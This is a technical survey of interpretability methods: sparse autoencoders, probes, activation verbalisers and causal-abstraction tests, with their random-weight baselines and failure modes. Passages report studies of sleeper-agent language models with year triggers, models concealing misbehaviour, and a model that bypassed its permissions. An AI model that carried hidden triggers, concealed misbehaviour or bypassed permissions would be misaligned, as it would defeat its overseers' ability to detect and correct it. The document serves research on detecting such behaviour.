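Probes need labels chosen in advance, but researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for features without them. Its encoder turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and its decoder approximates the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, *x* ≈ Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few nonzero entries in *z*. Researchers treat each entry, called a latent, as a candidate feature of the network, and often have a language model describe the text that activates it.

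For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them. To score a description, they showed it to Llama with a text in which some tokens were highlighted, and asked whether the highlighting was correct for that latent. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with new noise at every occurrence. Consistent token embeddings therefore seem to be enough to produce latents that Llama can describe, even if the later layers have learned nothing.

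The latents did differ. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random networks they stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The descriptions could be equally accurate because a single-token latent is easy to describe accurately. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in the smallest models, and they cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more from trained networks than from random ones. Their result is about the common scores for language models and does not rule out that some latents reflect learned computation.

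In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder. They fixed either the encoder's or the decoder's directions at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start, and trained the rest as usual. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, these restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying known concepts with single latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour with latents. Directions in the limited-movement version can still turn by up to 37 degrees, so they are not entirely random, but the small differences show that the scores depend little on learning the right directions.

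Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more frequent than others. All four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from directions that didn't generate them.

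### What the other safeguards assume

The most common precaution is to use only linear probes, on the assumption that such a simple probe can compute little itself, so the network must have done most of the computation. Some researchers add that later parts of a network also extract information from their input in a roughly linear way. Ivanova and colleagues object that most transformations between layers are nonlinear, so a linear probe can miss information that the network can use.

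Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, shows how this can happen. Researchers first tried to decode whether each square was empty, black or white, and only nonlinear probes worked. Linear probes succeeded once the researchers changed the labels to "empty", "mine" and "theirs", from the viewpoint of the player to move. A piece is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "theirs" on White's, and a weighted sum can't express whether two conditions match. The network did track the board, but the first linear probes failed because the researchers' labels differed from the network's.

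A researcher can count a probe's complexity against it instead of fixing a limit in advance. Voita and Titov do this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). In their setup, a sender has the activations and labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in batches, and both sides train the same probe on the batches already sent. Each new label then takes −log₂ *p*(*y*) bits, where *p*(*y*) is the probability the probe gives that label. Labels that follow a simple pattern need few bits after a few batches. Random tags keep needing many bits because each new word has its own tag to learn. With 45 equally likely tags, the first occurrences of 10,000 words would alone take about 55,000 bits. Voita and Titov tested the method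 on Hewitt and Liang's tasks and argue that it avoids the search for probe settings that selectivity requires.

Description length measures how easily a probe can extract a property, including how much data the probe needs. Researchers who rely on it assume that if a property is easy to extract, the network computed it. But some properties, such as whether a particular word is present, are easy to extract from the input itself. These will have short descriptions in a random network too, so researchers still need a baseline. A property the network has computed can also have a long description if it is stored in an awkward form, such as the prime factor with each digit spread over a pair of activations.

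Another proposal is to plot accuracy against complexity and examine the whole curve. Ivanova and colleagues cite an attempt to choose between probes this way, and object that the right balance depends on the purpose of the study. A privacy audit to determine whether anyone could recover a name from activations should use the strongest probe available, but a study of what the next layer can read should not. The shape of the curve also depends on the definition of complexity. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, reducing the number of hidden units made memorisation harder but dropout often didn't, so plots using these two measures of complexity could suggest different conclusions from the same data.

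Barez and colleagues recommend combining several of these checks: the simplest probe that works, control tasks, random baselines and description length. This makes sense because the checks fail in different cases. Barez and colleagues also advise following up with interventions on the network, although these too can produce convincing explanations of random networks.

### Storing features takes less than computing them

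Even a linear probe can do a small computation of its own. Suppose a layer has one direction for "the text is in French" and another for "the text is about cooking". A linear probe can add the two readings, each 0 or 1, and output yes when the total exceeds 1.5. It will correctly detect French cooking texts, though the network may never have combined the two features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 such pairs, and linear probes could detect all of them.

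A network can compute far fewer features than it can store. The difference matters because networks seem to use superposition, representing more features than they have neurons. They can do this by giving features directions that are nearly at right angles. When only a few features are active, a weighted sum can read each one with little interference from the rest. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so storing *m* features can take as few as *O*(log *m*) neurons.

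Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features takes many more neurons than representing them. For a broad class of tasks, including checking whether both members of each of *m* specified pairs are active, a network needs at least on the order of √(*m* log *m*) neurons and *m* log *m* weights.

Rearranging features shows where a bound like this comes from. A network can send *m* input features to *m* outputs in *m*! possible orders, and each order needs different weights. Specifying one order takes log₂(*m*!) bits, or roughly *m* log₂ *m*. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must be at least proportional to *m* log *m*. A layer of *n* neurons has about *n*² connections to the next layer of the same size, so *n* must be at least proportional to √(*m* log *m*).

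Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives their size as *O*(√*m* log *m*) neurons and *O*(*m* log² *m*) weights, in a constant number of layers. These networks give exact results for the pairs when at most two input features are active, and many of them can run in sequence without errors building up.

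Ignoring constant factors, storing a million features takes about 20 neurons, while computing them takes at least about 4,500. Doubling the neurons in a layer squares the number of features it can store but only about quadruples the number it can compute. Being able to decode many features from a layer is therefore weak evidence that it computes many.

The bounds don't determine which features a particular network computed. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents for a layer of 2,304 activations. The lower bound for computing that many features is about 1,100 neurons, ignoring constant factors, so the bound doesn't rule out that the network computed them all. We also can't tell from the bound whether the latents correspond to real features.

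### Recovering facts that a model does not state

Probe results are most convincing when the probe could not have produced the answer itself. For example, Gekhman and colleagues measured hidden knowledge with a linear classifier that ranked answers better than the model's own output probabilities did. The classifier worked from the activations the model produced while reading a question with a proposed answer.

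The test questions differed from the training questions, so the classifier could not have memorised the answers. It also could not have calculated them, because a weighted sum cannot derive a novel's author from the wording of a question. The facts about particular people and works had to come from the network's weights.

In 1,000 attempts, the model never gave some of the correct answers that the classifier ranked first. This suggests, with 95% confidence, that the model gives each of them less than about 0.3% of the time. The researchers had supplied these answers as candidates, so the result shows only that the activations distinguish a correct answer once someone proposes it. A tool that retrieved the answer without being given it would show more.

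Some of a classifier's advantage could also come from general patterns, such as certain kinds of answer being right more often. Testing on separate questions doesn't rule this out, because the same patterns can hold in both sets. Running the same classifier on a copy of the model with random weights would measure how much these patterns contribute, since such a copy still carries information about the text but contains no learned facts.

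A probe can also detect a state without being trained on examples of it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and co-workers (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a prompt indicating that the year was 2024. The probe was a single direction, obtained by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. For example, one prompt answered "yes" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", and its counterpart answered "no". No prompt contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Projecting activations onto this direction separated triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUROC above 0.99.

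The probe can't have learned the trigger from its own data, so the network must have made the separation easy to read. The meaning of the direction is less certain. MacDiarmid and co-workers suggest that triggered and normal activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them, including ones unrelated to danger. The probe might also be detecting only whether the year in the input is 2023 or 2024. Applying the same direction to a copy of the model without the backdoor would help distinguish these explanations.

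## Can a language model describe what another model's activations contain?

A probe can only choose among labels a researcher fixed in advance. A verbaliser is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words, so a researcher can ask it almost anything. But it has much more knowledge of its own than a probe does, and its answer may come from that knowledge instead of the activations.

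### How a verbaliser works

The researcher runs the target model, the one under inspection, on some text and saves the activations at one layer, for a single token or for all of them. The researcher then gives the verbaliser a prompt containing a question and some placeholder tokens. At the placeholders, the saved activations replace the verbaliser's own. The rest of the forward pass runs as usual, and the verbaliser writes its answer.

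The two models are usually copies of the same network, so the verbaliser's layers can already process the target's activations. If the networks differ, the researcher has to train a conversion between their activations, which often works badly.

In Patchscopes, an early method, the verbaliser needs no training if it is a copy of the target. The researcher inserts one token's activations into each of the verbaliser's layers in turn, and usually counts the result as correct if any answer is correct. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations, then inserts the activations of every token. Activation oracles extend this training to more tasks. Anthropic says these include answering yes/no questions, such as whether a text is positive, and predicting the text just before or after a token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations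 of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which needs no labelled examples. Its verbaliser describes an activation, a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction.

Verbalisers are the most expressive tools in use. A linear probe for a yes/no property of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, one for each activation in a layer, plus an offset. A verbaliser built from the same model has eight billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If the activations reveal only that the text is about France, the verbaliser can supply "Paris" from its training. If they encode the number 3,233, it may supply the factors 53 and 61 in the same way, even if the target model never computed them.

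### Answering without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. They asked whether the usual tests of verbalisers require privileged information. These tests cover six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The target model reads a text that mentions the country or athlete, and the verbaliser has to state the fact from the target's activations. As a baseline, they gave the same model the text and the question without the activations.

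| Model | Text only (%) | LIT (%) | Patchscopes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 64 | 38 |
| Ministral-8B | 68 | 61 | 27 |

On average, neither method beat the baseline. LIT did significantly better on two of the six tasks with Llama, but this may be because its training teaches the model to answer briefly, and only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted.

They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama along with the question. That copy also averaged 64%. Since activations usually preserve the prompt, a verbaliser could do well on these tests by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. The result doesn't prove that LIT works this way, but these tests can't rule it out.

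*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this problem text inversion and attributes many apparent successes of activation oracles to it, because most of their training involves predicting nearby text. A related post gives the example of a model that changes its approach while solving a problem. If the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may just have recovered the words "modular arithmetic" from the preceding text.

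### When the two models know different facts

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin and a favourite food. They trained the target, but not the verbaliser, on biographies of these people. In one version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes each name suggests. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, and the text-only baseline scored 36%. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's score fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes more often than the ones the target had learned. In a third version, the attributes were invented words, and both LIT and Patchscopes scored 0% on all six.

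A score of zero doesn't show where the process failed, because the researchers read only the first 15 layers and the target may retrieve a favourite food later. In the reverse test, which is more informative, they trained the verbaliser on a larger set of invented people, with at most ten possible values per attribute, and compared a target that had learned the same facts with one that had not.

| Method | Target knows the facts (%) | Target does not (%) |
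|---|---|---|
| LIT | 24 | 27 |
| Patchscopes | 35 | 37 |

These scores are averages over the six attributes. Both methods did about as well with a target that had never encountered these people (second column) as they did in the first column. If the answers had come from the target's knowledge, the scores in the second column should have dropped to the level of guessing.

The experiments used two older methods and models with about eight billion weights, so they don't show that every verbaliser fails this way. *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles can recover biographical facts that researchers trained into a target, even when the facts don't appear in the input. The oracles had never trained on activations from a target modified like this.

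### Does a model explain itself better than others do?

A verbaliser that is a copy of its target might have an advantage over any outside tool. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested a version of this idea, the privileged access hypothesis. It predicts that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. They used three kinds of question:

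1. What kind of text activates a given direction in the target's activations? The correct answers were published descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents.
2. How would the output change if an activation were replaced with one from a different input? For example, the activation for "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of" might be replaced with the one for "Rome".
3. How would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without the hint in the prompt?

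For the last two, they got the correct answers by making the change and running the target model. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to explain themselves and each other.

| Question | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | Llama | 76.2 | 70.3 |
| Replaced activations | Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Replaced activations | Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 |
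| Removed hints | Qwen | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Removed hints | Llama | 63.8 | 56.7 |

The first row gives a language model's rating, out of 100, of how well the descriptions matched the published ones. The other rows give the percentage of answers that were exactly right. In every comparison, the model explained itself better than another model did. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 on directions in the much smaller Llama.

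The larger model was at a disadvantage, though, because its layers have 8,192 activations and it needed a trained conversion from the target's 4,096. When Li, Guo and colleagues began by training the conversion to match the two models' activations, the larger model's score rose to 74.1. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, scored 77.0, about the same as the target itself. For this question, having activations similar to the target's seems to matter more than being the same model.

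The advantage on replaced activations also depended little on reading them. Qwen still scored 59.9 at predicting its own output when trained without the inserted activation, compared with 54.1 for Llama trained with it. The question about hints involves no inserted activations. A copy of the target could do both tasks by working out what it would do itself, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls self-simulation. Self-simulation may produce accurate explanations, but it does so by repeating the target's computation rather than reading the result from its activations.

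*Can LLMs Introspect?* also found that, in the tests it examined, a linear probe on the input embeddings predicted the answers as well as the model did. Success on those tests therefore didn't require access to anything the model computed in its later layers. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations from different model families did, even when the other models were stronger. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but not reliable. They cite a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, no better than they predicted another model's.

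### Do the descriptions help predict behaviour?

A description that explains why a model did something should help someone predict what the model will do in a slightly different situation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system built to test this. CHIVE runs a model on prompts, mostly from real users, looks for unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain some code in which randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the wrong range, typically 2 to 9. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When they were named "a" and "b" instead, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses.

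Karvonen and colleagues then showed a second model, the predictor, the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also query a tool up to five times. The test had 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed by at most 15. The table gives the AUROC, where guessing would score 0.5.

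| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The overall result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. The four people who ran the test had no obvious reason to want this outcome, since all of them had worked on activation oracles and three had worked on natural language autoencoders.

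The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its yes/no answer on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't, usually towards "no effect". As a result, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the others.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. They explicitly stated the cause for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. In one task about the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The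 descriptions were misleading about why Gemma chose that name, even though they may have accurately described what the activations contained.

CHIVE is a hard test for these tools because every cause is in the prompt, where the transcript-only predictor can read it. The tools have done better in auditing games, where researchers train a secret into a model and an investigator has to find it. A tool can contribute more when the secret never appears in the transcript. The CHIVE results also don't show that activations lack information about causes. Better tools might extract that information, or extracting it might require access to the weights. We also don't know how well the best possible predictor could do, since some edits may have effects that nobody can predict without trying them.

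Anthropic uses such tools in its published safety assessments, often to investigate what a transcript can't show, such as whether a model knew it was concealing misbehaviour. Karvonen and colleagues point out in their blog post about CHIVE that these findings often suggest a cause for the model's behaviour. For example, the finding that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought this was illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools only as suggestive evidence.

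Some researchers defend the tools as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases where a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, the right answer was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The test covered only these four cases, and a tool could still be useful for noticing something odd among thousands of transcripts.

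Karvonen and colleagues also tested for privileged access by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits on themselves and on each other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. Li, Guo and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two model families on the narrower task about hints. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ, but suggest that the effect may be fragile or may need more training data when the behaviour is this varied.

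### Newer verbalisers and the objections

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the clearest answer so far to text inversion. It used copies of a base model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it. A verbaliser trained only on the base model read the activations of three copies as they processed exactly the same text, and it gave three different answers. Because the text and the verbaliser were the same, the differences must have come from the copies' activations.

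The result may not apply to knowledge that a model acquires in ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind tends to leave conspicuous traces in the activations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how well interpretability tools work on such test models depends strongly on how researchers trained the models.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combined the activations for three words of an analogy and had a verbaliser describe the result. At the most informative position, 80–87% of descriptions named the fourth word, which completes the analogy. The figure was 77–82% for analogies where the third word's activations alone never led the verbaliser to name the fourth. The verbaliser was therefore responding to the combination. But the researchers made the combination themselves, so the target model may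 never have worked out the fourth word.

A description that allows accurate reconstruction may not be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that accurate reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to recreate the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 40 conversations. A scoring model scored the true description of an activation higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one, two or four false claims, it scored the true one higher only 56–64% of the time (chance is 50%). A description can therefore be specific enough to identify its activation and still contain errors that the reconstruction test barely detects.

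In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training to address such invented details. Their method, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description, whereas the standard method predicts a single one. In three model families, it limited the growth of invented claims during training while keeping the gains in usefulness. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to reconstruct text from the activations and a separate model to answer questions using only that text. This makes it easier to see where an answer came from, but the first model learns to recover the input, so the method is poorly suited to finding what the target model added to that input.

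### Controls for a verbaliser result

A convincing result needs a text-only baseline that is at least as capable as the verbaliser. The baseline should receive the same question and everything the target read and wrote. If the text alone is enough to answer the question, the verbaliser's success is little evidence about the target's internal computation. The verbaliser and the baseline should both give answers specific enough to mark right or wrong, since *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found many answers too vague to falsify.

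To rule out the verbaliser's own knowledge as the source of an answer, researchers can keep the text and the verbaliser fixed and change what information the target has learned. The answer should change with the target, and a correct answer about a target that lacks the fact should count as a failure. For the factoring example, they could train one copy of a model to memorise the prime factors of a particular 600-digit number, but not another. No verbaliser could plausibly work out the factors. If it gave them only for the trained copy, the factors must have come from the activations, though the copy would have memorised them rather than computed them.

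*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to name particular concepts even though the activations contain them. Before researchers treat a verbaliser's failure to name a concept as evidence that the concept is absent, they should confirm that the verbaliser can name it in a case where they know it is present.

A verbaliser's stated confidence cannot replace these checks. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on recovering secret words and found that their stated confidence did not help to tell whether an answer was right. Scoring each answer on a list of candidates worked best for this, and agreement among twenty sampled answers worked best when there was no list. Neither method shows whether the answer came from the target, because a verbaliser can be just as consistent when it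 answers from its own knowledge.

If the verbaliser's description includes a causal claim, researchers also need to change the supposed cause, in the prompt or the activations, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

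## Does intervening on a network settle which algorithm it runs?

A researcher can show that a network uses certain activations by changing them during a run. Probes and verbalisers can't show this because they only read activations. The same technique can test a proposed algorithm for how the network solves a task, but several algorithms can pass the test on the same network. If the researcher may translate activations into an algorithm's variables in any way, then under mild conditions every algorithm for the task passes. The value of the test therefore depends on how much of the computation the translation itself performs.

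### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

The usual framework for these tests is causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables and says which activations in the network hold each variable. The researcher then runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the activations for one variable with those from another input, the source. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm to predict the network's answer. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the network's answer matches the prediction for every such swap.

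A standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One natural algorithm uses a variable *B*₁ to record whether the first pair match and a variable *B*₂ to record whether the second pair match. It answers "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the same.

The following network is adapted from one in a paper by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Its inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄ are each 0 or 1. The first layer computes

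*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

The later layers compute *y* = max(0, |*s* − *t*| − 0.99(*s* + *t*)), where *s* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *t* = *h*₃ + *h*₄. The network outputs "yes" if *y* is 0 and "no" otherwise.

The hypothesis is that *h*₁ and *h*₂ together hold *B*₁, where two zeros mean that the first pair match. The table shows a swap that tests this.

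| Run | Input | *h*₁, *h*₂ | *h*₃, *h*₄ | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with *h*₁, *h*₂ from source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

In the base input, the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The swap changes *B*₁ to "different", so neither pair matches and the algorithm predicts "yes". The network also outputs "yes", although it output "no" for both original inputs. This is evidence against the rival hypothesis that *h*₁ and *h*₂ hold a copy of *x*₁, because the swap would then have replaced a 1 with a 1 and the output would have stayed "no".

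Geiger and colleagues write the general condition as *τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)). *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is a change to the network, *ω*(*i*) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and *τ* translates the network's state into the algorithm's. Changing the network, running it and translating the resulting state must give the same state as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running it.

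In practice, researchers try a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, guessing scores 50%.

### Finding the variables in a trained network

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to spread each variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier study of a network trained on hierarchical equality. No grouping of neurons in that network matched *B*₁ and *B*₂, but the algorithm fit once the researchers rotated the space of activations.

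The rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function *φ* that turns a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. The researcher applies *φ* to the base's and the source's activations, copies some coordinates from the source to the base, and applies *φ*⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations so the network can continue. In distributed alignment search, the researcher chooses which coordinates stand for each variable, freezes the network, and trains *φ* until the swapped runs give the answers the algorithm predicts.

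Like a probe, the map is trained on the right answers, and it can compute part of the algorithm itself. Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that shows how. The circuit computes *D*₁, which is 1 if the first pair match, and *D*₂, which is 1 if the final answer is "yes". It computes *D*₂ from all four inputs in a single step and outputs it. No variable records whether the second pair match. But *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal exactly when the second pair match, so an invertible map can turn *D*₁ and *D*₂ into *B*₁ and *B*₂.

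For the base input in the table, *D*₁ = 1 and *D*₂ = 0, so the map gives *B*₁ = 1 and *B*₂ = 0. Swapping in *B*₁ = 0 from the source leaves both at 0. The inverse map then recovers *D*₂ by checking whether *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the same. They are, so *D*₂ = 1 and the circuit outputs "yes", as predicted. But the map performed the last step of the algorithm, comparing *B*₁ with *B*₂, and the circuit only copied out the result.

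### With unlimited maps, every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen for any algorithm. Given a network that performs a task and an algorithm for the same task, some alignment map makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts. The theorem covers swaps whose values come from running the network on some input, possibly with other swaps already in place. It makes five assumptions:

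1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. (For transformers with random real-valued weights, this holds with probability one.)
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give that answer without a tie.
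4. The network is large enough. It has a separate neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly on every input.

The third assumption can fail for language models, because a model with a very large vocabulary may have tokens that it can never rank first. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

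The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Countably many inputs and swaps can put a layer into only countably many states. The real numbers are uncountable, so the map can give each state its own number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole state, and with it the input. The coordinate assigned to *B*₁, for example, determines everything about the input, not just whether the first pair match.

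After a swap, one coordinate comes from the source and the others come from the base. This mixture never occurs in an ordinary run, so ordinary runs don't constrain where the inverse map sends it. Both inputs can be recovered from the mixture, and so can the answer the algorithm predicts. The inverse map can send the mixture to activations that make the network give that answer, which exist by the third assumption. Slightly different activations give the same answer, so there are uncountably many of them, and each mixture can have its own, which keeps the map invertible.

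The resulting map is in effect a table of the algorithm's output for every possible swap. Suppose a network has memorised, for each number in a long list, whether its smaller prime factor is greater than 50. An algorithm that factors the number and then compares the smaller factor with 50 would fit this network perfectly, because the map would supply the factors. Aaronson's standard, that a translation should need less computing power than solving the problem, would rule out such a map.

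This proof, like the proof that transformers are injective, assumes unlimited numerical precision, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to networks on real computers. The experiments suggest that this makes little practical difference.

### Fitting algorithms to networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues trained a small network with three layers of sixteen neurons on a version of hierarchical equality in which each item is a list of four numbers. Its accuracy was above 99%. They then tested three algorithms: the one with *B*₁ and *B*₂, one that has only *B*₁ and does the rest in one step, and one that just copies the first item and then does everything else in one step. To match the variables to neurons, they tried direct assignment, linear maps (rotations and reflections), and nonlinear maps made from reversible neural networks. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and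 tested it on 10,000 new ones.

For the first two algorithms, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept the variables in a simple form. Nonlinear maps scored close to 100% in every layer, so the difference disappeared. When Sutter and colleagues gave the network random weights and tested the first algorithm again, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

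Accuracy for the third algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists, but the nonlinear maps were apparently too small to express it. They could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but reached at most 55% on the full training set. The network gave each of the 1.28 million inputs different activations, but inputs with the same pattern of matches had very similar activations, which makes it hard to recover the first item from them. Geiger and colleagues conclude from the experiments that the required maps are very hard to learn, but that was true only for this third algorithm.

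The second set of experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom found a coin, and Tom gave it to" with "Anna". The algorithm records in one variable whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA.

Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned this task. Yet the algorithm scored 100% with nonlinear maps on randomly initialised models of every size. Its score on the two smallest models was lower after training than before. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored close to 100% on this model throughout training. Linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's performance and came close to 100% only when it was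 fully trained.

These results go beyond the theorem in two ways. First, the theorem applies only to networks that perform the task, which a random network can't do. Second, it establishes only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences not in the training set, where a map that listed the training examples would fail.

A network that fails a task can still score well on an interchange intervention test for an algorithm that solves it. Without a swap, *φ*⁻¹ exactly undoes *φ* and the network gives its usual wrong answers, but with a swap, the map can produce activations that push the network towards the right answer. Interchange intervention accuracy counts only runs with a swap, so researchers need to compare it with the network's accuracy on ordinary runs. If the network follows the algorithm better with swaps than without them, the map is probably supplying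 part of the computation. Sutter and colleagues found that even with linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues' most direct test used networks whose algorithm was known. The task has three pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the first and second pairs both match or the second and third pairs both match. Equivalently, the answer is "yes" if the second pair matches and so does the first or the third. These two formulations give algorithms with different variables but identical answers. They trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's variables.

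With linear maps at that layer, each network's real algorithm scored about 100%, while the rival algorithm scored about 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. With nonlinear maps, the rival also scored close to 100%, so those scores alone would give no reason to prefer the real algorithm.

### Rocks and automata

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on a loose enough definition of "implement", a rock implements every finite automaton (a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules). A rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states. If someone labeled them with the automaton's states, in the order the automaton would visit them, the rock's history would match the automaton's run.

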